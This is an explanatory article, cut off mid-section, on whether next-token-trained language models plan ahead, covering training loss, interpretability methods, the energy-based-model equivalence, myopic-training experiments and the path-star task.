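# Does next-token training give language models plans and goals?

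## What is next-token training, and what would it mean to evaluate on more than one level?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each small unit of text that could come next. The large models behind chatbots and coding assistants learn to do this from enormous collections of existing text. They write even a long essay one unit at a time, adding each unit to the text used to compute the next. In ordinary use, they cannot go back and delete a unit.

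People disagree about whether a model trained to predict the next token plans ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a growing suspicion that such a model is only a gifted improviser, unlike humans, who imagine and revise their plans before acting on them. But language models also write coherent stories, working programs and rhyming couplets, which seem hard to produce without some regard for what comes later. *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same contrast between a training method that looks short-sighted and output that mostly does not.

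Much of the disagreement is about how a model weighs the candidates for the next word. In one-level evaluation, the model scores each candidate only by its fit to the text so far and represents no later word or outcome. In multi-level evaluation, a candidate's score depends partly on how it relates to something later that the model represents, such as the rhyme at the end of a line or a result that the text should bring about. A model could write one word at a time using either kind of evaluation, because both produce the same kind of list of probabilities.

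### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Different models split text in different places. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

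Because the training text already exists, the training program has the right answer to hand. Say it was "all". The penalty at that position, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token: −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A probability of 1 for the true token would have meant no loss at all. Over a text with T predictions the loss is the average

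L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t),

where the sum runs over every position t. A procedure called gradient descent nudges the network's weights, the numbers that fix what it computes, in the direction that lowers this average. Next-token training consists of repeating that over a very large body of text.

The formula includes only the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. It has no term for truth or for what happens in the world after someone reads the text. Any computation inside the network that lowers the loss will do, so we can't tell what a trained model represents from the objective alone.

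During this training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where it would have written something different. If it favoured "all" after "So long and thanks for" but the text reads "the", its next prediction starts from "So long and thanks for the". Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term that Bachmann and Nagarajan credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Researchers disagree about how it affects a model's ability to look ahead.

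During generation there is no true text to supply, so a separate procedure picks a token from the distribution and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, but the resulting prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, often after sharpening them. The procedure sharpens them by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature, set below 1, before it applies the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

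A single word of output is therefore weak evidence about what the model computed. If "your" turns up after "thanks for", it may have been sampled by chance, so a careful experimenter looks at the probabilities themselves or at many samples. Bachmann and Nagarajan warn that "next-token prediction" can mean either the training or the generation, and that an objection to one need not apply to the other. For example, a model might have learned to predict well and still get a long answer wrong because of one unlucky sample early on.

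### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has had only next-token training, on a large body of text. It continues text, which may not mean doing what the text requests. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint examples from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both are reasonable continuations, but neither is a useful answer.

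Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still next-token cross-entropy, and only the text has changed. Later stages change the objective. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes highly graded responses more likely. When the grade applies to a finished response, training can make an early token more likely because of what it led to.

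The boundary is less clear in practice than these definitions suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a fully open family of models. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion more, and an extension to long documents adds another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model. Instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and "thinking traces", or reasoning written out before an answer, so the Olmo 3 base model has already had next-token training on text that resembles an assistant's responses. Studies that use a recent base model to find out what ordinary human writing teaches need to account for this.

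### What happens inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw the architecture as a row of columns, one for each input token, each a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. A token enters at the bottom of its column as a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. The list at a given layer and position is an activation. At the top of each column, the model converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token, even where the input already contains the next token.

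The columns exchange information through attention. At each layer, the activation at one position takes in a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, with the largest weights on whatever the network treats as most relevant. It never draws on later positions, so an activation halfway through a sentence cannot contain a copy of the words still to come. Any information it holds about them is a forecast computed from the words so far. Information does pass forward, so the model can use what it computed at the fifth word when it reaches the twelfth.

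### How researchers look inside

When a person judges a text, psychologists can only infer from the verdict which cues that person used. With a language model, researchers can record, replace and restore every internal state, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*. Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques for doing this into observational ones, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses. Nearly every dispute about planning in language models eventually involves this distinction.

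A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some piece of information from a model's activations, such as the grammatical role of a word or the identity of a word still to come. If it succeeds, the information is present. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this shows the information is available, not that the model uses it to produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also urges caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Ma and Rui (2026) warn in *Where's the Plan?* that a sufficiently flexible probe may also memorise the answers itself, so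 its success can overstate what the model's activations contain.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". If replacing a single activation in the Colosseum run with one from the Eiffel run makes the model answer "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. A null result is harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists some reasons: the patched activation may be incompatible with the rest of the run, or several redundant circuits may do the same job, so that changing one doesn't change the output.

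In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, or scales one that is already there, and records how the output changes. Laubrock, for example, shifts the model's internal state for a text along the direction that separates human-written from AI-written texts, to test whether the model's classification of the text changes too. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without intervention, since a strong intervention may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

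Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single number in them often contributes to many unrelated concepts. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use transcoders, auxiliary networks that stand in for one component of each layer and express its computation as a long list of features. Nearly all the features are zero on any given input, and ideally each responds to a single concept. A feature circuit is a graph of these features, with arrows showing how much each one directly raises or lowers others and, in the end, the scores of particular tokens. An active feature is evidence that the model represents the corresponding concept. The arrows are causal claims, exact only while the model's attention pattern stays fixed, and researchers test them by setting a feature to zero or multiplying it. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists four results that should all hold before researchers trust a circuit: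 patching it restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement circuit preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to fresh examples.

### Four readings of the question

Suppose a model is writing to a shop on a customer's behalf and has written "The kettle stopped working after two days, so I would like". It might continue with "a refund" or "an exchange". Someone who says the model is looking ahead at this point could mean any of four things.

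The mildest reading is *lookahead* in the probabilities. The token "an" fits here only if a word such as "exchange" or "apology" comes after it, so an accurate model gives "an" about the combined probability of all such continuations. That probability depends on later text, but the network can compute it without representing any noun. It may have learned how often "an" follows "I would like" in letters of complaint, which would be one-level evaluation. One could test this reading from outputs alone, by inserting a sentence saying that the shop never gives refunds and checking whether the probability of "an" goes up.

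*Preparation* is a claim about the model's internal computation. By the time it has processed "two days", the model may have computed what sort of remedy the writer wants, although this hardly helps predict the next token, which is a comma. Computing something at one position that is useless for the next token but useful for later ones is called pre-caching. A probe that recovered the remedy from the activation at "days" would be some evidence of it, but we would also need to show that later positions use this information. One way is to delete it and check that the prediction after "I would like" gets worse while the prediction after "days" does not. Even then, the model might have prepared only a general topic rather than a particular word.

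*Planning*, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, does require a particular later word or concept, and it must meet two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of, say, "exchange" that causes it to write "exchange" at some point beyond the next token, which is forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that suit the later one, such as "an" instead of "a", which is backward planning. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model has not worked back from the city to the verb. In the kettle letter, a researcher could test for planning by replacing the representation of "exchange" with that of "refund" before the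 model writes the article. If the model is planning, both the article and the noun should change.

Other definitions of planning set different conditions. Ma and Rui distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can find, from a "causally active planning site", where a patch changes what the model later writes. A patch that altered only the final word of a line would meet their stricter standard but fail the backward condition. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues expect a good planner to keep several futures open and compare them before committing to one, and to build its later decisions on its earlier computations. By that standard, a model that went straight to "exchange", without representing "refund" as an alternative, would hardly qualify. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions don't require any comparison of alternatives, so they demand less of a planner, but they are easier to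 test because each specifies an effect that can be checked by intervention. They also fit multi-level evaluation closely, because the score of "an" depends on a noun that the model already represents.

The remaining reading, *pursuit of an outcome*, concerns the kettle itself. A system is goal-directed to the degree that it uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, and it should keep doing so when changed circumstances call for different words. Suppose the outcome is a working kettle in the customer's kitchen. If the shop replies that this kettle is out of stock, the system should ask for a different one, or take the refund and order elsewhere. Once a working kettle arrives, it should stop writing letters.

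No single completion can establish that. The evidence has to come from behaviour across many situations, and in some of them the most likely continuation must lead away from the outcome, as when an exchange of letters drifts into a quarrel about delivery dates. Without such cases, we can't tell pursuing the kettle from imitating persistent customers well. We would also have to ask whether the goal was the model's or that of the customer it writes as.

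These readings make increasingly strong claims, but a stronger one does not always imply the weaker ones. A thermostat keeps a room warm without representing any later word. An agent might reach an outcome through reasoning it writes out in full, with very little hidden planning between tokens. A model can also plan a noun two words ahead without having any goal for the kettle.

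## Do next-token probabilities already take later text into account?

In the kettle letter, an accurate probability for "an" depends on nouns that haven't been written yet. The same is true of every token in every text, because the probability of a whole text breaks down into the probabilities of single tokens. Some researchers take this as a reason to think that next-token prediction inherently involves planning. The mathematics is sound, but it puts very few constraints on what happens inside a model.

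### A sum over every continuation

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the tokens before it. For a text of two tokens, P(AX) = P(A) × P(X after A). The rule also works in the other direction. Anyone who knows the probabilities of all whole texts can find the probability of a next token by addition. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, write it as a ratio:

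The probability of a next token is the total probability of all texts that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the text so far.

Suppose a language has only three texts, each two tokens long. AX has probability 0.3, AY has 0.3 and BZ has 0.4. AX and AY both begin with A, so the first token is A with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. X and Y each have probability 0.5 after A, and Z is certain after B.

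Now suppose the probability of AY falls to 0.1 and that of BZ rises to 0.6. An accurate model has to lower the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the text before A hasn't changed. This is lookahead in the mildest of the senses defined earlier.

But counting is enough to get this probability, as it was for "an" in the kettle letter. In a training set of 100 texts in the original proportions, 60 begin with A, so a program that counts first letters gets 0.6 without reading a single second letter.

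### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

In the original language, A is the more likely first token, but BZ is the most likely whole text. Greedy decoding therefore starts with A and ends with AX or AY, each of which has a probability of only 0.3. The probabilities are still correct, because A's 0.6 is the sum of the probabilities of AX and AY.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. A temperature of 0.25 raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescales the results. The probability of A goes up from 0.6 to 0.84, and BZ, which was the most common text, becomes the rarest, at 0.16. If we instead raise the probabilities of the three whole texts to the fourth power and rescale, BZ goes up to 0.61. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove with a similar example that the two procedures differ. Sharpening token by token adds up the probabilities of a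 token's continuations before raising the total to a power. Sharpening whole texts raises the probability of each continuation to the power first, which favours a token with one very probable continuation over a token with many less probable ones.

Sharpening whole-text probabilities exactly would require summing over all possible completions of every candidate token, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out. Karan and Du approximate it by taking a draft from a base model, having the model rewrite everything from a random position onwards, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on how probable the two whole texts are. Without further training, this nearly matched a standard reinforcement learning method on a set of maths problems and beat it on a set of programming tasks. They describe whole-text sharpening as having an implicit bias towards planning, but the bias comes from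 the procedure, which compares finished drafts. If ordinary sampling from the base model already favoured the best complete texts as strongly, the rewriting would have gained little.

A model can predict next tokens accurately without computing which complete text is most likely. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct an example from a logical formula with, say, three variables that can each be true or false. The model writes three random digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, to set the variables. If these values make the formula true, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one more random token before the end. Each text that makes the formula true therefore has a probability of 1/8, and every other text has 1/16. Finding the most likely text means solving the formula, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all long formulas.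 But each of the first three digits is always equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model can get their probabilities exactly right without using the formula.

Ordinary next-token probabilities cover all endings in proportion to how common they are, so a model needs a further calculation to aim for a particular one. To make a text in the three-text language end in Z, a writer has to multiply the probability of each first token by the chance that a text starting that way ends in Z. That chance is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the writer chooses B. With a real vocabulary, the chance is a sum over an enormous number of continuations. Pachet and Roy prove that computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for a requirement as simple as ending at a fixed length.

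### From scores for whole texts to scores for tokens

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the most precise version of the argument that next-token prediction involves looking ahead. They compare two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score, R, and applies a softmax over all possible texts:

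P(text) = exp R(text) / Σ exp R(every possible text).

Such a model judges a text as a whole, but sampling from it is difficult because of the huge sum in the denominator. An autoregressive model, the kind behind chatbots, scores one token at a time. If q(s, y) is the score of token y after the text so far, s, then

P(y after s) = exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ exp q(s, y′),

where the sum runs over every token y′ that could come next. V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the scores at that point. It works as a soft maximum: it is never below the highest score, and it rises when several tokens score well.

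To connect the two models, Blondel and colleagues split R into local scores r(s, y), one for each token. A split always exists, because one can give every token except the last a local score of 0 and put the whole of R on the last. They then work backwards through the text. Nothing follows the final token, so there q = r. One step earlier, summing over all the final tokens that could follow adds a V term. Repeating this all the way to the start gives

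q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y).

A token's score, q, is its local score, r, plus V, a summary of everything that could come after it. Subtracting V from q recovers r, so each set of local scores corresponds to exactly one set of token scores, and both models give every text the same probability.

In the three-text example, we can let R be the natural logarithm of each text's probability, which is −1.20 for AX and AY and −0.92 for BZ. The table assigns all of R to the second token.

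| Token | r | V of what follows | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.6 |
| B at the start | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.4 |
| X after A | −1.20 | none | −1.20 | 0.5 |
| Y after A | −1.20 | none | −1.20 | 0.5 |
| Z after B | −0.92 | none | −0.92 | 1 |

Both texts that start with A score lower than BZ, but V is higher after A because two endings at −1.20 have a log-sum-exp of −1.20 + ln 2, or −0.51. If the recursion used an ordinary maximum instead, V would be −1.20 after A and −0.92 after B, so B would have the higher value. The recursion with a maximum finds the most probable text, but computing the correct probability of the next token requires the log-sum-exp.

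Researchers in reinforcement learning call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. A Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The soft version describes an agent that also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Blondel and colleagues treat the text so far as the situation and adding a token as the action, with r as the immediate reward and V as the value of the future. The ln 2 in the example is the bonus for the free choice between X and Y.

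### What the mapping leaves open

An agent that obeys a Bellman equation sounds like a planner. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, in its lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a system that predicts the next word perfectly as "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

This is right as a description of the output. But two people could produce the same output in the three-text language in different ways. Anna draws a slip from a hat that holds AX, AY and BZ in the right proportions, and copies it out. Ben writes A with a probability of 0.6, and tosses a coin to choose between X and Y only after he has written A. Nobody could tell their texts apart, however many they read, but only Anna knows her second letter before she writes the first.

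A lookup table can also satisfy the recursion exactly, even though its row for the start (A 0.6, B 0.4) contains no information about X, Y or Z. The table needs only two other rows, one for the position after A and one for the position after B. Blondel and colleagues prove their result for functions in general, which they picture as "(gigantic) arrays" of scores, so the result does not depend on how a system produces its scores. It therefore cannot help us choose between one-level and multi-level evaluation.

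The recursion holds even for models that predict badly. The probabilities a network gives to the tokens after A always add up to 1, so the probabilities it gives to all texts beginning with A add up to the probability it gave A. We could compute the matching r and V from the token scores of a network with random weights. A model's probabilities are connected to real later text by their accuracy, which has to come from training.

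Blondel and colleagues note that R is the logarithm of a text's probability, up to a constant. It would therefore also be a mistake to read r as something the model wants. BZ has the highest R in the example because it is the most common text. If most complaints about kettles ended in a quarrel, texts with quarrels would have a high R too. Reinforcement learning adds a separate reward for some outcome, which changes the scores.

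The probabilities also don't determine how much of a token's score comes from the future. Adding the same constant to every score at one position leaves the softmax unchanged, so we can choose the token scores to be the log-probabilities themselves. Then A gets a local score of ln 0.6, X and Y get ln 0.5, B gets ln 0.4 and Z gets 0. The whole texts score the same as before, and the first token still has the right probabilities. But V, the term that seemed to represent the future, is now 0 everywhere, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The algebra therefore can't show whether a network computes anything like V, which is a question about its activations.

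### What a finite network can learn

Next-token training does at least optimize for the right function. The losses on a text's tokens sum to the negative log probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Blondel and colleagues prove that, if the models can represent any function, training a token-by-token model with teacher forcing has the same minimum loss as training an energy-based model on complete texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing for failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues use their result to reply that the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach.

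That difficulty could be considerable. An energy-based model can read a finished text in both directions before scoring it. As Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, an autoregressive model has to produce both the local score and the value of all possible futures from the earlier text alone. With 8 tokens in the vocabulary and texts of length 4, converting token scores into a score for one text takes on the order of 8 × 4 = 32 steps, while converting text scores into exact token scores means summing over 8⁴ = 4,096 texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of only 20 tokens, the number of texts has 94 digits. No computer could store a table of that size, so a real network has to use some shorter method to make good predictions. It might represent likely later words, though in many places learning which words tend to follow which might be good enough.

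Some next-token probabilities are hard to compute because they depend on later text. Suppose each text is a logic puzzle followed by a correct answer. A finished text is easy to check, but to give the first token of the answer its correct probability, a model needs information about the solutions before it has written any of them. Lin and colleagues prove that there are distributions in which whole texts are easy to score but the next-token probabilities are intractable. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no autoregressive model of reasonable size can fit these distributions for long texts, however much training data it has. This result applies to models that compute each probability directly. Lin and colleagues also show that models can avoid this limit by first generating hidden intermediate steps, and Blondel and colleagues suggest written-out reasoning as a direction for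 further work.

Together with Pachet and Roy's formula example, this means that accurate prediction can require no computation about the future, more than a network can do, or any amount in between. Ordinary prose presumably requires an intermediate amount, which probably varies from word to word.

Blondel and colleagues also bound how far errors in the token scores can move the trained model from the ideal one. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference in log-probability between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. For texts of up to T tokens, the divergence is at most 2T times the largest error in any token score. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the bound is 0.08 for texts of 4 tokens and 20 for texts of 1,000. A divergence of 20 corresponds to a typical text being hundreds of millions of times more likely under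 one model than under the other. The real divergence may be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that the two models are close on long texts. They add that some transformer can approximate the ideal scores as closely as one likes, provided that its internal vectors grow with the size of the vocabulary, but this does not establish that gradient descent will find the necessary weights.

Their experiments use tiny models so they can compute the sum over all texts exactly. One setting has 8 tokens and texts of length 4, and the other has 4 tokens and texts of length 8, which makes 65,536 possible texts. They trained an autoregressive transformer and an energy-based one on the same artificial distributions, at two sizes (3,633 and 76,609 parameters). Both kinds of model converged to the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After conversion with the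 recursion, the energy-based model's scores were close to the autoregressive model's. When nearly all the probability fell on a single text, the distributions still converged but the scores did not.

These results confirm the algebra and show that gradient descent can reach the minimum in small cases, but they are weak evidence about lookahead in language models. The larger network had more parameters than there were texts, so it could have memorised something close to a table. The target probabilities came from a mathematical formula or from random numbers, so the networks had no grammar or meaning to exploit. The researchers compared losses and scores but did not examine the networks' internal representations.

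Full-sized base models do not reach the ideal. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested four model families, from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. They compared each model's loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token while it writes its own text. The two would be equal in a perfect model. In the tested models, loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while entropy kept rising.

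Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of improvement typical of such text, shrinking the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Results on code improved faster. The researchers' explanation is that a model occasionally samples a token that was rare in its training data, and the text it writes afterwards deteriorates.

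Cao and colleagues propose a theoretical remedy that looks much like the V term. It adjusts each candidate token's score according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token. They prove that, with good enough predictions of this uncertainty, the adjustment would close the gap without raising the loss on human text. A model at the minimum of its training loss would not need the adjustment. The method takes far too much computation to use in practice, because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

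## Does training push a model to prepare for later tokens?

In next-token training, the loss at each position depends only on the token that actually came next. At "days" in the kettle letter, that token is a comma. But later positions read the activation at "days" through attention, so it also affects how well the model predicts "exchange" several words later. Training therefore shapes that activation according to its effect on both predictions.

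### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Suppose the training text reads "The kettle stopped working after two days, so I would like an exchange". After the model has made its predictions, the training program works backwards through the calculation to find the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each weight would change the total loss. When the model predicts "exchange", attention may bring in information from "days". The loss on "exchange" then depends on the activation at "days", and so on the weights that produced it. If a slightly different activation there would have made "exchange" more probable, the loss on "exchange" pushes the weights towards producing that activation.

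Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write this as a sum. For the weights as the network uses them at position i,

gradient = (effect on the loss at i) + (sum of the effects on the losses at all later positions).

The first term improves the next prediction, and the second improves what later positions can read. Earlier losses don't appear, because attention only carries information forward.

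Training can therefore reward preparation, but we can't tell from the sum how much preparation a model learns, because an activation that is good for predicting the next token may already suit later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts two explanations for the information about later tokens in activations. In pre-caching, the model computes something only for the sake of later positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for the next token are also the most useful later. For example, a model that has recognised a complaint by the time it reaches "days" might predict the comma and "so" a little better, and the same information would then help it predict "exchange". A probe at "days" could succeed under either explanation.

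To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues use myopic training, which removes the second term of the gradient. The model still reads earlier activations, and the weights that do the reading still learn. But when the training program works backwards from the loss on "exchange", it ignores how changing the weights would also have changed the activation at "days". A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but it has no training signal for pre-caching. The myopia gap is how much higher its loss is than an ordinary model's.

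### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a lot. At each position the model receives a random number and a switch. When the switch is off, the right answer is the number itself. When the switch is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. A network with only two layers would struggle to calculate ten sines and add them up all at once. It is much easier to calculate each sine as its number arrives and add up the ten results later. But the model doesn't need a number's sine for the answer at that number's own position, only for later answers.

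The ordinary models learned the easy method. Their error, scaled for how often the switch was on, was between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. A linear probe recovered the sine of the current number from the first layer of the ordinary models. The probe could not have calculated the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary models calculated the sines even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, where about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰) were never needed.

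Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models on products of numbers with up to five digits and padded the numbers with zeros. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so the network can use those positions to work on the answer. An ordinary model got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers exactly right with padding to ten digits. A myopic model got 39% with padding to five digits and only 5% with padding to ten. The extra positions did not help the myopic model and probably made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

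### How much preparation ordinary text produces

These tasks show that transformers can learn to pre-cache when it helps, but language may rarely require it. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. A third model, which could see only the current token, reached 5.33. Reading earlier activations therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model had no training signal for pre-caching but still got about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

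Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the ordinary model's earlier activations but learned only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

In the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that the larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot. That would be preparation rather than planning, because a difference in loss does not show that the model planned any particular later word. The Pythia runs also started from models that had already had ordinary training, so they measure the effect of switching to myopic training. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained myopically from the start might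 do better or worse. All these are early results on small models and short passages.

A later test found a much bigger gap. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.12 for GPT-2. The two studies used different texts and networks, and they also stopped the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues kept training the weights that extract information from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that extraction, so their myopic models also had less opportunity to learn how to extract this information. This may explain part of the difference, and it makes 0.76 a poor estimate of the effect of pre-caching alone.

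Probes found grammatical information, such as parts of speech, about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching. Information about a token's position in the whole story depended more on pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues also identify a third way that apparently useless information can get into an activation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at "like", the network may compute it at "days" too. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they traced how the network came to represent squares that had no bearing on the next move. The training signal from predicting the next move contributed nothing they could distinguish from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and sharing apparently contributed more. Finding a feature before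 the model needs it is therefore weaker evidence of preparation than it seems.

They then studied Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For thousands of internal features, they measured whether removing the feature mainly changed the next prediction or later ones. The features with the largest effects on later predictions, relative to the next one, often had to do with code or other formal text. But a linear predictor of tokens up to five places ahead relied less on those features than on the ones that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is an average over ordinary text, though, so a model could follow breadcrumbs at nearly all positions and still pre-cache at the few where a later word matters.

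Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones interfere with each other. They inserted an extra step after every token to make the prediction. That step dropped out of memory after a short while, but the activation at the token itself stayed available to all later positions. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But much of that came from the extra computation. A control model with the same extra step, but no separation of the two jobs, lowered the loss by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Separating the jobs lowered it by about another 0.02 at every size. The two jobs seem to compete, but only slightly, and the results give little reason to think that the competition grows with scale.

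### Why fixed text does not reward steering

Under teacher forcing, the text is fixed, so a model's prediction never changes what it has to predict next. The model can therefore lower its loss by preparing to predict "exchange", but not by making an exchange more likely to come up.

Suppose that 60% of letters like ours continue with "a" and 40% with "an", and that the rest of the letter is easier to predict after "a", with a loss of 1 rather than 3. The average loss on the rest of the letter is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the model raises its probability for "a" to 0.9, this average stays at 1.8, because 40% of the letters still continue with "an". But the average loss on the article itself rises from 0.67 to 0.98, so training pushes the probability back to 0.6. If the model's own choice of article decided which letter it had to continue, the same change would reduce the later loss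 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Training could then favour steering towards predictable letters.

During next-token training, gradients from later losses reach earlier positions through activations. They don't pass through word choices, because the text is fixed and the model doesn't choose any words. This training therefore rewards the model for predicting the text, but not for causing one continuation rather than another. Reinforcement learning is different because it scores text that the model wrote. Published model output can also end up in the training text of later models.

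But a customer who wants an exchange picks words that might get one, so a model that represents the customer's aim may predict those words better. When the same model later writes a letter, an activation that raised the probability of "exchange" during training will raise it again, and the sampled word will become part of the letter. A prediction can therefore work as a plan, even though training rewarded it only as a prediction.

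### The path-star task

In the cases above, losses on later tokens helped the model learn to prepare. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task where those losses don't help. The model gets a map of nodes joined by one-way edges. Several arms lead away from a start node and never meet, and the model must write the path from the start to a goal at the end of one arm.

Take a map with two arms, 7→3→9→5 and 7→8→2→6. The prompt lists the edges in random order:

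3→9, 7→8, 2→6, 7→3, 9→5, 8→2. Start: 7. Goal: 5.

The right answer is 7, 3, 9, 5, which is easy to find by working backwards. The only edge into 5 comes from 9, and the only edge into 9 comes from 3, which is next to the start. But the model has to write 3 before 9, so it must trace the route internally before it writes the first step. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that the longer the arm is, the more steps the model must look ahead to predict the token for that first step.

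With teacher forcing, the input includes the true path up to the token that the model is predicting:

| Token to predict | Path in the input | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Trace back from 5 to 9 and from 9 to 3 |
| 9 | 7, 3 | Look up the edge that starts at 3 |
| 5 | 7, 3, 9 | Look up the edge that starts at 9 |

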